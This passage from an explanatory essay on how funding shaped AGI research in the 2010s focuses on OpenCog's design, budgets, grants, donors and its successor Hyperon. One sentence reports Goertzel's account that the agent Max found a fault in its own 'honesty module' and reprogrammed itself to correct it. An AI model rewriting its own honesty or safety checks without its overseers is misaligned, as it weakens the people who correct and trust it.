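# AGI research in the 2010s: who paid for it, who doubted it, and how money shaped the work

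## What AGI research was around 2010 and where its money came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and act across a wide range of tasks. Many writers add that it must do so about as well as a human. Narrow AI is built for one task or a few related ones. In 2010 the AI systems in practical use were narrow, and the researchers openly working toward AGI could have fit in one conference hall. Most funders and many AI researchers thought AGI was too distant to fund. Over the next ten years, AGI researchers sought money from public agencies, clients, investors and donors, and each funder's terms affected what they built.

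The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. IBM's Watson looked general because in early 2011 it beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where the questions can be about almost anything. But to use Watson's technology in insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it, and people would have had to score the relevant data by hand. The paper compared this to performing brain surgery on a person every time the job changed.

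No AGI existed, so examples of it were imaginary. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) mentioned a robot that goes to university and passes under the same marking as the human students. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, had described the target in 2005 as a system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do for pay. Adams and colleagues took this as their working goal.

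Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum noted in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) that an AI can be general without being very sophisticated, although most people who use the term "AGI" assume high ability too. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a 2012 volume on the theory of the field, used "general" to describe a capability that isn't restricted to a fixed set of problems and could extend to fundamentally new areas, though it need not solve every problem. They left the precise definition for the field to work out.

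There is still no agreed definition of AGI. An early one by Ben Goertzel, the field's main organiser, required "a reasonable degree" of self-understanding and the ability to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, asked what degree is reasonable and which problems count. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, using a test his interviewer had just proposed, which was whether an AI could build a company worth a billion dollars. Days earlier, a group at Google DeepMind had proposed a far stricter test, under which a system must at least match the median adult on ten separate mental faculties. A funder who asked in 2010 what the money would buy could have heard answers that differed at least as much.

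### Why AI had turned to specific tasks

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build thinking machines. Their most ambitious projects failed, and during the 1970s and 1980s most of the field turned to special-purpose solutions for problems in particular domains. Wang (2007), in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes this shift partly to the difficulty of the original problem. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, called the resulting systems "performance programs", meaning programs with high but very specialised competence. People in the AGI community described these narrow systems in slightly different tones. Williams (2007), in *CFP*, an announcement of the first AGI conference, presented them as steps towards the original goal, while Adams and colleagues wrote that the field had "largely settled for" them.

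Funding was probably part of the reason, along with difficulty. In the United States, most federal money for AI came from the Department of Defense, especially its research agency DARPA, while the health institutes and NASA paid for uses that served their own missions. An agency with a medical problem can find out fairly quickly whether a diagnostic program helps doctors, but it has no comparable way to check whether work on a thinking machine is on schedule. This is only a partial explanation, since public agencies also paid for long-term research into cognition, but it does suggest why a researcher with a choice of projects would have picked the one with a measurable result.

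In 1995, Nilsson believed that the field was about to return to general-purpose systems, and that these new programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. Calls for such systems returned later than he expected. Wang dates them to roughly 2004 to 2007, and says that even then the subject was "less taboo (though still far from popular)".

### The name and the people who used it

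The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" was in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. The paper, which few people read, warned of new arms races and was unconnected to any research programme. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems, conscious or not, that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a human's place in nearly any industrial or military operation. He worried that a state with such machines could run its arms factories and plan wars without people, who tire and sometimes refuse.

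The term arose a second time in about 2002. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not much like the term but preferred it to the alternatives. "Strong AI" implied that everybody else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used the phrase for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter for the same book, supports Goertzel's date because it already uses "AGI" while still giving the book's main title as "Real AI".

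Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* appeared in hardcover on 30 November 2006, according to the publisher's record, with a copyright date of 2007. The electronic edition followed in January. Wang dates the book to 2006, and citations usually use 2007. Goertzel gives 2005, which looks like a slip of memory, as the same note also puts the second AGI conference a year late. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) said that what set AGI work apart was an explicit focus on engineering general intelligence "in the short term". This was a bold claim when most of the profession thought the goal remote, and a funder could hold them to it.

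By Wang's account, about 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006. The first full conference took place in Memphis, Tennessee, in March 2008. According to the organisers' page for AGI-08 (2008), more than 130 people came, and the committee accepted 49 of 66 papers. The organisers created the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in May 2008 and launched it in 2009. The AGI Society publishes it.

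About 100 people attended the second conference, in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009. Goertzel (2009) reported in *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence* that most came from universities, and that the rest included entrepreneurs, independent researchers and a few people from firms such as Google and AT&T. The organisers received 67 papers and accepted 33 as full papers and 13 as position papers. Goertzel (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, described this as a substantial increase in submissions, but the Memphis page lists 66 for the first conference, one fewer than in 2009.

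The fourth conference, in 2011, was the largest up to then, with more than 200 people. Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* relays Goertzel's impression that the mood had become less maverick and more like "normal science". He was hardly a neutral observer, since he had chaired the 2009 conference and his curriculum vitae (Goertzel 2021) also lists him as chairman of the AGI Society. The attendance figures are less open to that doubt, and they show that the community grew several times over in five years but was still tiny.

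### Three neighbouring groups

The AGI community overlapped with researchers who had older names, better-established methods and, often, steadier money.

Cognitive architecture researchers design a fixed structure in which memory, learning, reasoning and action fit together, and many of them do it to explain human psychology. One example is ACT-R, which Wang includes among representative AGI projects. It has a set of if-then rules. When several rules fit the current situation, an equation weighs the expected benefit of each against the effort it takes, and the system applies the one with the highest value. Other equations determine whether and how fast it can recall a fact, based on how often and in what context it has used that fact before. Researchers then give the model and human volunteers the same task and compare the results. A grant reviewer can check that comparison whether or not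 the model ever becomes generally intelligent. The field overlapped with AGI research. Adams and colleagues took their list of requirements for an AGI almost unchanged from John Laird and Robert Wray, who worked on cognitive architectures.

Brain modellers try to reproduce the brain's structure in software. Writers disagree on whether this counts as AGI research. Fitzgerald and colleagues include it, reasoning that a working copy of a brain would have general intelligence, so their survey of 72 active projects lists Lausanne's Blue Brain project alongside small companies that did not study the brain. Wang sees a risk that modellers may spend years on biological detail that intelligence does not need.

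Mainstream machine learning was by far the largest of the three groups. Its researchers wrote programs that improved at a given task by training on data, and around 2010 a trained program could usually do only that task. They could easily show progress by reporting the percentage of correct answers on a public set of test questions, then reporting a higher percentage the next year. Few of them said they were working on AGI.

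### Four kinds of money

A researcher who wanted to build a general system around 2010 had four places to look for money. The funders differed in what they wanted in return and how long they would wait. The periods below are typical, but individual deals varied.

| Kind of money | What the payer expects | How soon | Who judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Published findings and trained researchers | Three to five years | Other researchers, or an agency's programme manager |
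| Application contract | A tool that solves the client's own problem | Months to about two years | The client |
| Venture capital | Shares worth many times what the fund paid | About ten years, with signs of growth before each new round of investment | Later investors, and finally a buyer or the stock market |
| Gift | An honest attempt at something the donor cares about | No fixed date | The donor |

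Researchers in neighbouring fields could win grants more easily than AGI researchers could. Reviewers came from the wider AI field, where most people did narrow work, and a proposal to build a whole mind gave them little to check after three years. Some public money did go to general designs. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that many of the academic projects in their survey had funding from military research agencies such as DARPA, and that the military connections they could identify mostly involved basic research. Researchers on those projects tended to describe their aim as understanding intelligence.

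An application contract is easier to win because the client need not believe in AGI. The client wants data analysed or a program written, and the researchers hope to do the work with parts of their general system and keep the improvements. But the client pays only for what it needs. Goertzel ran two software firms, Novamente and Biomind, with Pennachin as chief technology officer of both. OpenCog, the general design that Goertzel's group opened to outside programmers in 2008, depended heavily on such contracts.

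Venture capital is money that a fund invests in young companies and must return to its own backers, with a profit, within about ten years. It can pay for a large team at once, which the other kinds of funding seldom could. But the fund has to sell its shares before it closes, so it can't profit from a company whose only product is twenty years away unless someone else buys the company sooner. DeepMind's founders sought venture capital anyway. When they started the company in London in 2010, Legg put AGI on the front page of the first business plan, according to Kahn.

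Gifts came with the fewest conditions, and in 2010 they were mostly small. The sponsors Goertzel thanked after the 2009 conference, for example, were two universities or their laboratories, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website, the Japanese investor Joi Ito's Joi Labs, one private individual, an educational foundation, and Goertzel's own firm, Novamente. Sponsors like these can pay for a few days of meetings in a Virginia hotel, but employing thirty programmers for ten years takes far more money, and a donor who gives that much can also lose interest and stop.

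### The partial-progress problem

All but the most patient funders want evidence of progress before a project is finished. AGI researchers had great trouble showing that an unfinished general system was closer to working than before. Goertzel and Wigmore explained this partial-progress problem with an invented example.

Suppose that human-level AGI needs ten components, such as several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning, and that they work only by helping one another. A system with all ten is as capable as a person. With eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything, so a team that has built six has almost nothing to show for more than half the work.

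Most of the difficulty comes from their second supposition, that for any single task somebody can write a program that is much simpler than those six components and does the task better. This is plausible because a part that must cooperate with nine others is harder to build than a part that works alone, and they said that their own experience with OpenCog supported it. One test they discussed was to walk into an unfamiliar American house and make coffee. If a funder used this test, and Team A entered its six components while Team B entered a machine designed for kitchens, Team B would win the test and the money, but the result would not show which team was closer to AGI.

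Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that researchers should not worry much about impressive intermediate results, though they granted that they had proved nothing. They said they would love to have a rigorous test to persuade sceptics and funding sources. But teams with bad designs can use their argument as easily as teams with good ones. A team that has built six of its ten components will fail the coffee test whether those six are sound or useless, and either way it can say that the remaining four will make the difference.

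One suggestion from readers of the post was to test systems on a large set of varied tasks, since a program built for one of them would fail the rest. Goertzel replied that somebody must decide how much each task counts, and that different weights would rank different systems first. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, wanted to look at how a system had acquired its skill, and to credit the coffee-maker only if it had learned simpler things first and built on them. Goertzel thought a programmer could fake this too, by building in the final skill and having the system reveal it in stages. The first suggestion still seems better, because the weights matter much less when one system beats another on nearly every task.

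Adams and colleagues thought a fine-grained measure of AGI was practically impossible for the time being, so they laid out milestones that followed human mental development from birth to adulthood. They also quoted Laird and Wray's warning that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the others. A system at the level of a two-year-old might therefore be a fifth of the way to AGI or at a dead end. In a 2014 survey, also called *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel still found it fairly straightforward to say how one would recognise a finished human-level AGI, but he continued to regard measures of partial progress as controversial.

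In 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published the kind of number that Goertzel and Wigmore had found so hard to define. The team divided general intelligence into ten domains and gave OpenAI's model GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent, as Kahn reports. The score measures what the model could do across those domains, not how much work the other 43 per cent would take. But a system with a score like that was already useful to a great many people, contrary to what the ten-component example suggests. GPT-5 is a large language model, a kind of system that grew out of mainstream machine learning and became capable in many domains while plainly incomplete. Wang objects to equating such models with AGI, but they show that at least one route towards general ability produced results that a funder could see along the way. Hardly anyone in the AGI community was pursuing that route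 in 2010.

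## OpenCog, 2008 to 2020: a general design built with money for applications

Goertzel's group meant OpenCog to grow into a human-level AGI. Its ideas were older than its release as open-source software in 2008. Between 1998 and 2001, Goertzel had an AGI research team of 45 people at a company called Webmind, where he tried to produce intelligence from many small programs running across the internet. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), the technology of the time was inadequate for this. At his next firm, Novamente, Goertzel kept the theory but reorganised the software so that a few large processes worked on one shared store of knowledge, which suited ordinary computers better. The 2008 release contained much of Novamente's code.

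OpenCog was only a framework. The design for the mind that would run on it was called CogPrime and filled a two-volume book of about 900 pages, *Engineering General Intelligence*. Goertzel finished drafting the book in 2010, and it came out in 2014. In 2010 he estimated that about 40 per cent of the design existed in code.

### A shared store and the processes that used it

The central part of OpenCog was AtomSpace, which stored the system's knowledge as a network. A link in an ordinary network joins two points, but a link in AtomSpace could join any number of points and could also connect to other links. AtomSpace could therefore represent a sentence such as "Anna thinks the cup is in the kitchen". One link connects the cup with the kitchen, and a second connects Anna with the first link. The developers called both points and links "Atoms", and they could attach numbers to an Atom, such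 as the probability that a statement is true.

A process retrieved information from the store by sending it a pattern with a blank. The pattern "the cup is in X" matches the first link in the example, giving the kitchen as the answer. Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, wrote the matching software, which gradually grew into something close to a programming language. A network of Atoms could also represent a program, so in principle the system could examine and change its own methods.

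Several processes read from AtomSpace and wrote their results back. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) drew conclusions from uncertain knowledge. Suppose a robot has found that 90 per cent of balls roll when it pushes them, that 80 per cent of things that roll end up out of its reach, and that 10 per cent of things that don't roll end up out of reach too. It has no record of how often balls in particular get away. PLN can estimate this by adding up the two ways in which it can happen:

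P(out of reach | ball) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

The vertical bar means "given that the thing is a". The sum assumes that a ball that rolls is as likely to get away as anything else that rolls, and likewise for a ball that doesn't roll. If this assumption is false, the answer will be wrong, and the errors can grow over a long chain of such steps. PLN also gave each statement a second number showing how much evidence there was for it.

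The next component, MOSES, searched for small programs that could do a given job. It started with simple candidates, scored each one on examples, varied the best scorers, and repeated this many times. Programmers call this evolutionary learning because it resembles breeding. In the CogPrime design, MOSES supplied knowledge of how to do things and PLN supplied knowledge of facts.

A large store contains far more than any process can examine at once, so OpenCog also had a component for allocating attention. It gave each Atom an amount of importance, which the Atom could pass on to its neighbours, a little like money. If someone mentions the kitchen, the kitchen Atom gains importance and passes some to the cup and kettle Atoms, and the other processes examine these Atoms first. The system could eventually delete Atoms that stayed unimportant.

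Two more components dealt with input. DeSTIN was a vision system that could recognise handwritten digits, and RelEx used hand-written rules to work out the grammar of English sentences.

### Why the parts were supposed to need each other

None of these components was remarkable alone. Goertzel's main claim was that a general intelligence with realistic computing power must have different processes for different kinds of memory, and that each must help the others to cut down their searches. He called this cognitive synergy. Each process has to search through a number of possibilities that grows explosively as the problem gets larger. If MOSES has to write a program of twenty steps and can choose among ten instructions at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible programs, and testing a million of them per second would take about three million years. A reasoner that can combine any fact with any other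 has a similar problem.

*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), an analysis of several AGI designs, describes the basic case, in which MOSES cannot produce an answer with high confidence and so uses PLN and the system's store of facts. For example, if a robot is searching for a way to build a tower, PLN can conclude from the stored facts about balls that nothing will stay on top of one. MOSES can then skip every program that starts with a ball at the bottom.

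In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2017) tried to make this precise. He defined being stuck mathematically, then described synergy by comparing the effort that different routes to a result require. Roughly, two processes have synergy if translating a problem into the second one's terms, working on it there and translating the result back takes less effort than continuing with the first one alone. Because translation also takes effort, it isn't enough for two components to share a memory. If PLN takes an hour to pass MOSES a result that MOSES could have computed by itself in ten minutes, the combination is slower than MOSES alone.

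This claim made the partial-progress problem acute for OpenCog. Goertzel was building a system much like the imaginary one he and Wigmore had described, which could do almost nothing until most of its ten components were in place. In 2010 he said of OpenCog that having 40 per cent of a brain doesn't give you 40 per cent of what a brain can do. If PLN gave poor results, PLN's own design could be bad or the processes meant to help it could be missing, so a funder had no obvious point at which to count a failure against the plan.

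But a smaller experiment could have given a funder some evidence about synergy long before there was any AGI. The team could have given MOSES a set of problems to solve alone, and then the same problems and the same computing time with PLN available. If the pair had solved many more, that would have been evidence for synergy. In 2017 Goertzel hoped that his formal model would help people evaluate the degree of synergy in real designs. For most of OpenCog's early life, though, even the test with MOSES and PLN would have needed engineering that nobody had done. Around 2011 one developer listed the parts of OpenCog that a newcomer could try out together and left out MOSES, because it still ran as a separate program. In 2017 Goertzel described the full design, by then renamed PrimeAGI, as still under construction.

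### What the clients needed

Goertzel said that, apart from the basic infrastructure, the team had chosen the 40 per cent largely according to what was useful for Novamente's application projects, not what would make the best platform for AGI.

One of these projects was a virtual dog that Novamente developed with the Electric Sheep Company for Second Life, an online world in which people move about as animated characters. The dog could learn new tricks by imitation and from rewards, so the project was closer to AGI research than most paid work. According to an OpenCog announcement in LittleSis, a public database of links between people and organisations, the dog never went on sale because the market for virtual worlds had declined. OpenCog kept the software as a demonstration. Around 2011, anyone who wanted to see it needed two computers, or one that could simulate a second, because OpenCog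 ran on Linux and the dog's virtual world ran on Windows.

Other clients wanted language processing or signal analysis. OpenCog's GitHub page describes its past work in robotics, finance, genomics and predicting risk from doctors' notes as "side quests". A company that wants to predict share prices has no reason to pay for the work of making its predictor share a memory with a grammar parser and a robot's vision system, although Goertzel's theory depended on that work. An OpenCog developer complained at about the same time that, outside Hong Kong and one student laboratory in China, the team could contribute only through loosely related contracts, which did not always help OpenCog itself.

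The contracts kept experienced people employed, and some also led to improvements in the common code. Without the contracts, there might have been no OpenCog after 2008. But the contract work produced tools that were useful separately, while the project's central claim was about what they could do together.

### The $25 million plan

In October 2010 Goertzel set out what it would cost to build CogPrime directly. He called this the minimum team for reasonably fast progress.

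| Work | People |
|---|---|
| AI development | 10 |
| Making OpenCog run efficiently on many machines | 5 |
| Robotics | 5 |
| Building a virtual world | 5 |
| System administration, testing, project management and documentation | 5 |
| Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and a business manager | 3 |
| Total | 33 |

He put the average cost at $130,000 a year for each person, including overheads, in an American city cheaper than Silicon Valley. Thirty-three people would cost $4.29 million a year. He rounded this up to $5 million to include powerful computers and an office, or $25 million over five years. He thought it would take about $35 million in Silicon Valley. If the group moved to somewhere like Brazil or China, he expected to pay about $13 million if it took many of its American staff along, or $10 million ($2 million a year) with more local staff.

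With $25 million over five years, Goertzel aimed to build an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated character with roughly the understanding of a small child. The last chapter of his book described how it would respond to the request "Build me something surprising out of blocks." It would have to understand the words, judge what a person would find surprising, plan a structure and build it. Five years was Goertzel's best guess, but he allowed that it might take three, or seven to eight, which at $5 million a year would cost between $15 million and $40 million. He also acknowledged that the team would have to solve several research problems on the way, each hard enough for a doctoral thesis.

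Most of the budget is ordinary arithmetic, and the salaries look reasonable. The weak point is the estimate that 165 person-years would be enough to build an AGI toddler. Nobody had built one, so there was no record to base the estimate on. Goertzel thought it would be enough because the whole system ought to reach human level if every part worked more or less as he expected, and existing computer science made it very likely that the parts would. Even if he was right about each part, that doesn't settle whether the parts would help each other enough, a question he was still trying to state precisely in the 2017 paper.

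### Why donors hesitated

Goertzel said that he had talked to a fair number of people who could have paid for the whole plan, and that many of them respected the project and would have funded it if they had been confident of success. But a rich person who asked an AI expert at the local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. Even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom many people thought wildly optimistic, gave a date of 2029, and Goertzel guessed that an investor who believed Kurzweil would start worrying about AGI in about 2025. Potential donors were not going to read 900 pages, which contained a careful argument that the design ought to work but no proof. The conference papers were too short for anyone to judge the design.

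He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a striking demonstration that he hoped would make governments take AGI seriously, as the first artificial satellite had done for space flight in 1957. The best candidate was the toddler, or a version of it good enough to amaze people. But he couldn't build the demonstration without the money it was meant to attract.

The plan also fitted badly with the argument that Goertzel and Wigmore published the following year. If they were right about partial progress, even the right design was very unlikely to produce a striking early demonstration. A sensible donor who watched a virtual child stack blocks would have asked whether the programmers had simply written a block-stacking program. To show that they hadn't, Goertzel would have had to let the donor choose new tasks on the spot, which would have required much more of the finished system.

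Some people were glad OpenCog hadn't got the money. One reader of the budget objected that nobody knew how to make a self-improving AI safe, and that faster work on OpenCog would bring the end of the world a little closer. Goertzel replied that he had never seen a rigorous argument for that danger. He thought researchers would learn more about safety by building and testing systems than by theorising about them in advance.

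### Toy robots in Hong Kong

OpenCog came closest to steady public funding in Hong Kong. The city's Innovation and Technology Fund offered matched grants, which the government paid only if a private sponsor contributed a set share. Its aim was to get universities and companies to work together, and the titles of the OpenCog projects sounded practical. According to the announcement in LittleSis, a laboratory at Hong Kong Polytechnic University had won a grant for a toolkit to create intelligent characters in video games.

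A second grant, covering 2013 and 2014, was titled "Software Enabling Toy Robots to Learn, Communicate, Emotionally Bond and Display Individual Personalities", according to LittleSis. Gino Yu of the university was the principal investigator. Goertzel was the lead corporate sponsor and, in his own words, "very hands-on" in directing the research. The fund paid 90 per cent and Novamente 10 per cent, according to another LittleSis entry. The robot maker Hanson supplied two small humanoid robots. The plan was to publish the software as open source, and neither the government nor the university would own the rights to it.

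This project was much closer to the AGI toddler than a program for predicting share prices. A robot that learns and communicates needs perception, memory, language and action, and the researchers could present all of that as work on toys. But the project was small. *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence*, a proposal for further funding, gives the grant as HK$2.6 million, or roughly $342,000, plus a private share of $38,000. This paid for six junior researchers and programmers for two years, or 12 person-years, compared with 165 in Goertzel's budget. The project spent about $190,000 a year, a tenth of what even his cheapest plan needed.

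Some of the private share came from the American financier Jeffrey Epstein, who had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution and to procuring a minor for prostitution. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel lists three gifts that went towards the private share of Hong Kong grants: $20,000 in 2013, $45,000 in 2014 and $35,000 in 2015. He puts all Epstein's funding since 2001 at about $360,000 and says that about $100,000 of it came after the 2008 sentence, although the gifts he lists from 2009 onwards add up to about $260,000. He says that he believed Epstein's version of the case without checking it, and that he deeply regrets dealing with him. In *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, an investigation for the *South China Morning Post*, Mycroft reports that no evidence connects Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

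Mycroft found that Epstein provided at least $113,000 for OpenCog between 2010 and 2015, and that this helped Goertzel secure at least HK$8.9 million in government grants. The grants come to roughly $1.14 million at the usual rate of about 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, or about ten dollars of public money for each dollar from Epstein. That is close to the nine-to-one ratio implied by the fund's own rules. The ratio rises to more than eleven to one if only the $100,000 in Goertzel's list of matching gifts is counted.

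These ratios are approximate. Both of Mycroft's figures are minimums, Goertzel reconstructed his list mainly from old emails, and some of the $113,000 may have paid for things other than the private share. Epstein also wasn't the only source of that share. Even if the whole 2013 gift went to the toy-robot grant, it covered only a little over half of the $38,000 required. Nobody can say how much of the public money depended on Epstein, since another sponsor might have given $20,000 or $45,000. But OpenCog was so poor that the matching rules made a small gift unusually valuable and gave Goertzel a strong reason to keep asking a donor he might otherwise have dropped.

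Altogether, the grants that Mycroft counted and Epstein's $113,000 come to about $1.25 million, one-twentieth of the $25 million plan.

### The public and the token buyers

Goertzel also looked for money outside governments and rich individuals. A crowdfunding campaign in 2013 raised far less than his budget. He spent much of the decade in Hong Kong as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, where he led the software team for Sophia, a humanoid robot that became famous for its television appearances.

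In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a network on which developers can offer AI programs to customers and to one another, with payments recorded on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls). The idea went back to his time at Webmind, when he already wanted to keep any central owner from controlling early AGIs. That December, SingularityNET raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens that people could later use to buy services on the network.

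This was more than the full American budget of 2010, and the buyers had not required a demonstration of an AGI toddler first. But they had bought into a marketplace, which SingularityNET had to build. A token buyer can also profit without any progress towards AGI if someone else will pay more for the token. The sale shows that Goertzel could raise a large sum when he had something people could trade. It is not a clean test of what OpenCog would have done with $25 million, since only some of the money could go to the design.

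### The forecast for 2021

In 2011, the roadmap on OpenCog's website set out a series of developmental stages leading to "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019 to 2021. In an online discussion at the time, a sceptic argued that OpenCog could succeed only if some AGI program was simple enough to write with existing software tools and this team had the right idea of how to write it. He thought each condition improbable and the two together vanishingly unlikely.

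One of the developers in Hong Kong answered that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough. He thought the work was unlikely to take more than about 20 years, given adequate funding. Another comment gave the date on the website about a 12 per cent chance and called the date ambitious but not that extraordinary. A further remark was that people usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, typically because they want to signal confidence.

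The sceptic was right about the outcome. By the end of 2021 nobody had built a human-level AGI on OpenCog, or an AGI toddler of the kind Goertzel had described. By about 2020 a number of the developers were thinking of rebuilding the system almost from scratch. The developer's forecast of 20 years with adequate funding is harder to judge, because the project never had anything close to the funding Goertzel called adequate. Because of that condition, theSceptic's being right about the outcome doesn't refute the forecast, but the condition also makes the forecast much less useful to anyone deciding whether to fund the project.

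### Too little money, or the wrong parts

Goertzel attributed the slow progress to a lack of money. He wrote in 2010 that he had the design, the software framework and people who could do the work, and lacked only proper funding. In early 2026 he still said that AGI had been very hard to fund for most of his career.

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist known for his work on data compression, gave a different account on an AGI mailing list in January 2019. He said that DeSTIN and MOSES had never run on hardware powerful enough for anything beyond toy problems. RelEx, he said, had the usual faults of hand-written rules. It broke easily, struggled with ambiguous sentences, and had no good way to learn from ordinary text. He also said that AtomSpace worked poorly across many computers and that the developers had never properly integrated it with the rest of the system. He added that the system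 had no large body of knowledge and that investors and developers had lost interest.

Mahoney, who had asked Vepstas about OpenCog's future, was responding to "The status of AGI and OpenCog", which Vepstas had published on the project's blog on 27 January. In Mahoney's summary, Vepstas compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone can look at the sky through binoculars but important discoveries require something like the Hubble telescope. This sounds like Goertzel's explanation, although a space telescope costs billions of dollars and Goertzel had asked for 25 million. When Mahoney posted his much harsher list, Vepstas (2019) called it a "very nice post" and said the two seemed to be "on the same wavelength".

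The explanations overlap, because weak hardware and poor scaling are both partly a matter of money. Goertzel's budget included five programmers whose whole job was to make OpenCog run well on many machines, but an application client with one modest problem had no reason to pay them. It would be unfair to blame the design for every fault they might have fixed.

Webmind's record gives reason to doubt that money was the main thing missing. The company had employed 45 people on AGI research, more than the 33 Goertzel asked for in 2010, and after about three years it had produced a prototype and some lessons. Goertzel valued the lessons, and he could fairly say that computers had improved since then and that he had refined the plan. But Webmind's record still weakens the claim that a team of about that size, working on similar ideas, would build an AI with a toddler's abilities in about five years.

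Later statements from the project also support part of Mahoney's account. Goertzel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that OpenCog had run into limits mainly in scalability and ease of use. Two of the developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to Torch, a widely used neural network library, so that it could both reason with symbols and learn from raw data. The combination was inefficient because OpenCog was considerably slower than the neural software, especially when that software ran on graphics processors, as most mainstream machine learning did by then. More staff might have made OpenCog faster, but a design whose parts constantly exchange data slows down badly when one part is slow.

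Integration may also be difficult for a deeper reason, which is that the components have to be adjusted together. Goertzel discussed AI systems that improve their own code in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement and ASI for artificial superintelligence. He observed that a promising component always needs a good deal of adjustment before it works at a practical scale, and warned that a team trying to adjust dozens of components at once inside a single agent faces "an intractable global optimization problem". He still wanted to combine components, but more gradually. His warning describes a serious risk for the 2010 plan. A change to MOSES can alter what information it needs from PLN, and a change to PLN can then alter which Atoms should get attention. More programmers can try more adjustments, but each adjustment may also create more work for the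 other programmers.

Funding explains the slow pace and the odd selection of parts well, but it does not explain the confidence of the roadmap, which the group published without having the money to carry it out. Evidence about funding also cannot show that the parts would have worked together as Goertzel expected, because the team never got far enough to find out.

### Hyperon

The rebuilt system is called OpenCog Hyperon. It keeps AtomSpace and most of the theory, including cognitive synergy, but the developers redesigned the software for speed and ease of use. The main addition is a programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are part of the AtomSpace network, and when they run they can rewrite other parts of it, including other programs. The developers hoped to remove some of the barriers between PLN, MOSES and the attention component by writing all three in MeTTa. Goertzel had decided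 in the 1990s that AGI researchers should avoid inventing languages, because so many had spent their careers on the language and never got to the AGI. He thought this case was different because his team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed.

In 2024, OpenCog's GitHub page still described the older AtomSpace code and its supporting software as active, stable and supported. The page's list of core parts included a component for routing data, described as a replacement for the "attention bank" of the older design.

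In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues wrote that human-level AGI would "defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures", citing large language models and anything centred on them as examples. The agents they later built on Hyperon combine a language model with AtomSpace and explicit reasoning. The first, Max Botnick, used an architecture called OmegaClaw. OmegaClaw's control loop, which receives messages, selects skills and acts, is only about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from the partner company Fetch.ai. Goertzel reported in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* that Max had found a mathematical fault in its own "honesty module" and reprogrammed itself to correct it.

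Max has worked alongside about 60 AGI researchers since February 2026. On 8 December 2026 SingularityNET opened a test version of Omega Hive, a platform for teams of such agents, with places for the first 100 users. People can ask an agent what it believed when it made a mistake, see how confident it was and where the belief came from, and correct it. PLN is one of the two reasoning systems the agents can use. ASI Alliance, a group of projects that includes SingularityNET, quotes Goertzel as saying Hyperon now has "extremely fast and scalable" versions of AtomSpace and MeTTa. If so, the team has dealt with one of Mahoney's main complaints.

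Goertzel said at the launch that Omega Hive was "not yet a human-level AGI", though he felt it was closer in character to one than other agents he had used. He had found that commercial coding agents needed him to step in too often. This is the impression of one experienced user, who is also the founder. The language model makes it hard to tell how much the older ideas contribute, since an agent with a good enough model can converse, plan and write programs without an AtomSpace. An informative test would compare an Omega agent with the same language model without Hyperon's memory and reasoning, on tasks that neither team of developers had chosen. The same kind of test could have been run on MOSES and PLN ten years earlier, and it would now cost much less.

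## NARS and AIXI: programmes that needed little money

Pei Wang was director of research at Webmind, Goertzel's company, until April 2001. That July he began teaching at Temple University in Philadelphia, where he still works on NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), a reasoning system he started in the mid-1980s as a student in Beijing. In 2000, Marcus Hutter published his first account of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, and he developed it at universities and research institutes.

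Neither man needed a staff of 33 like the one in Goertzel's budget. Academic salaries paid for most of the work, and students did much of the rest. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted NARS and AIXI among the 72 AGI projects active in 2020, when the largest projects had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest.

### Reasoning with too little knowledge and time

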